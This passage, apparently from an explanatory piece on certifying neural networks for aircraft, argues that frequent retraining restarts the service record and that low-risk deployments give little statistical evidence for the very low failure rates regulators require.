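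The manufacturer could retrain the network on the recorded failures, but the FAA requires safety assurance for every new version. Frequent updates would fix known faults sooner, but each update would restart the service record and leave less time to discover rare faults. If the manufacturer released two versions a year, each would collect only 100,000 hours, and the best available bound would double to 3 × 10⁻⁵.

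The same difficulty affects the FAA's plan to start with low-risk functions and move up to riskier ones. A million trouble-free hours with a cruise-altitude adviser would provide very little evidence of how often a camera misses a glider. Their main benefit would be experience with a method of developing and checking networks. That experience might justify using a well-tested network for a somewhat more demanding function under supervision, but it would do almost nothing to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.
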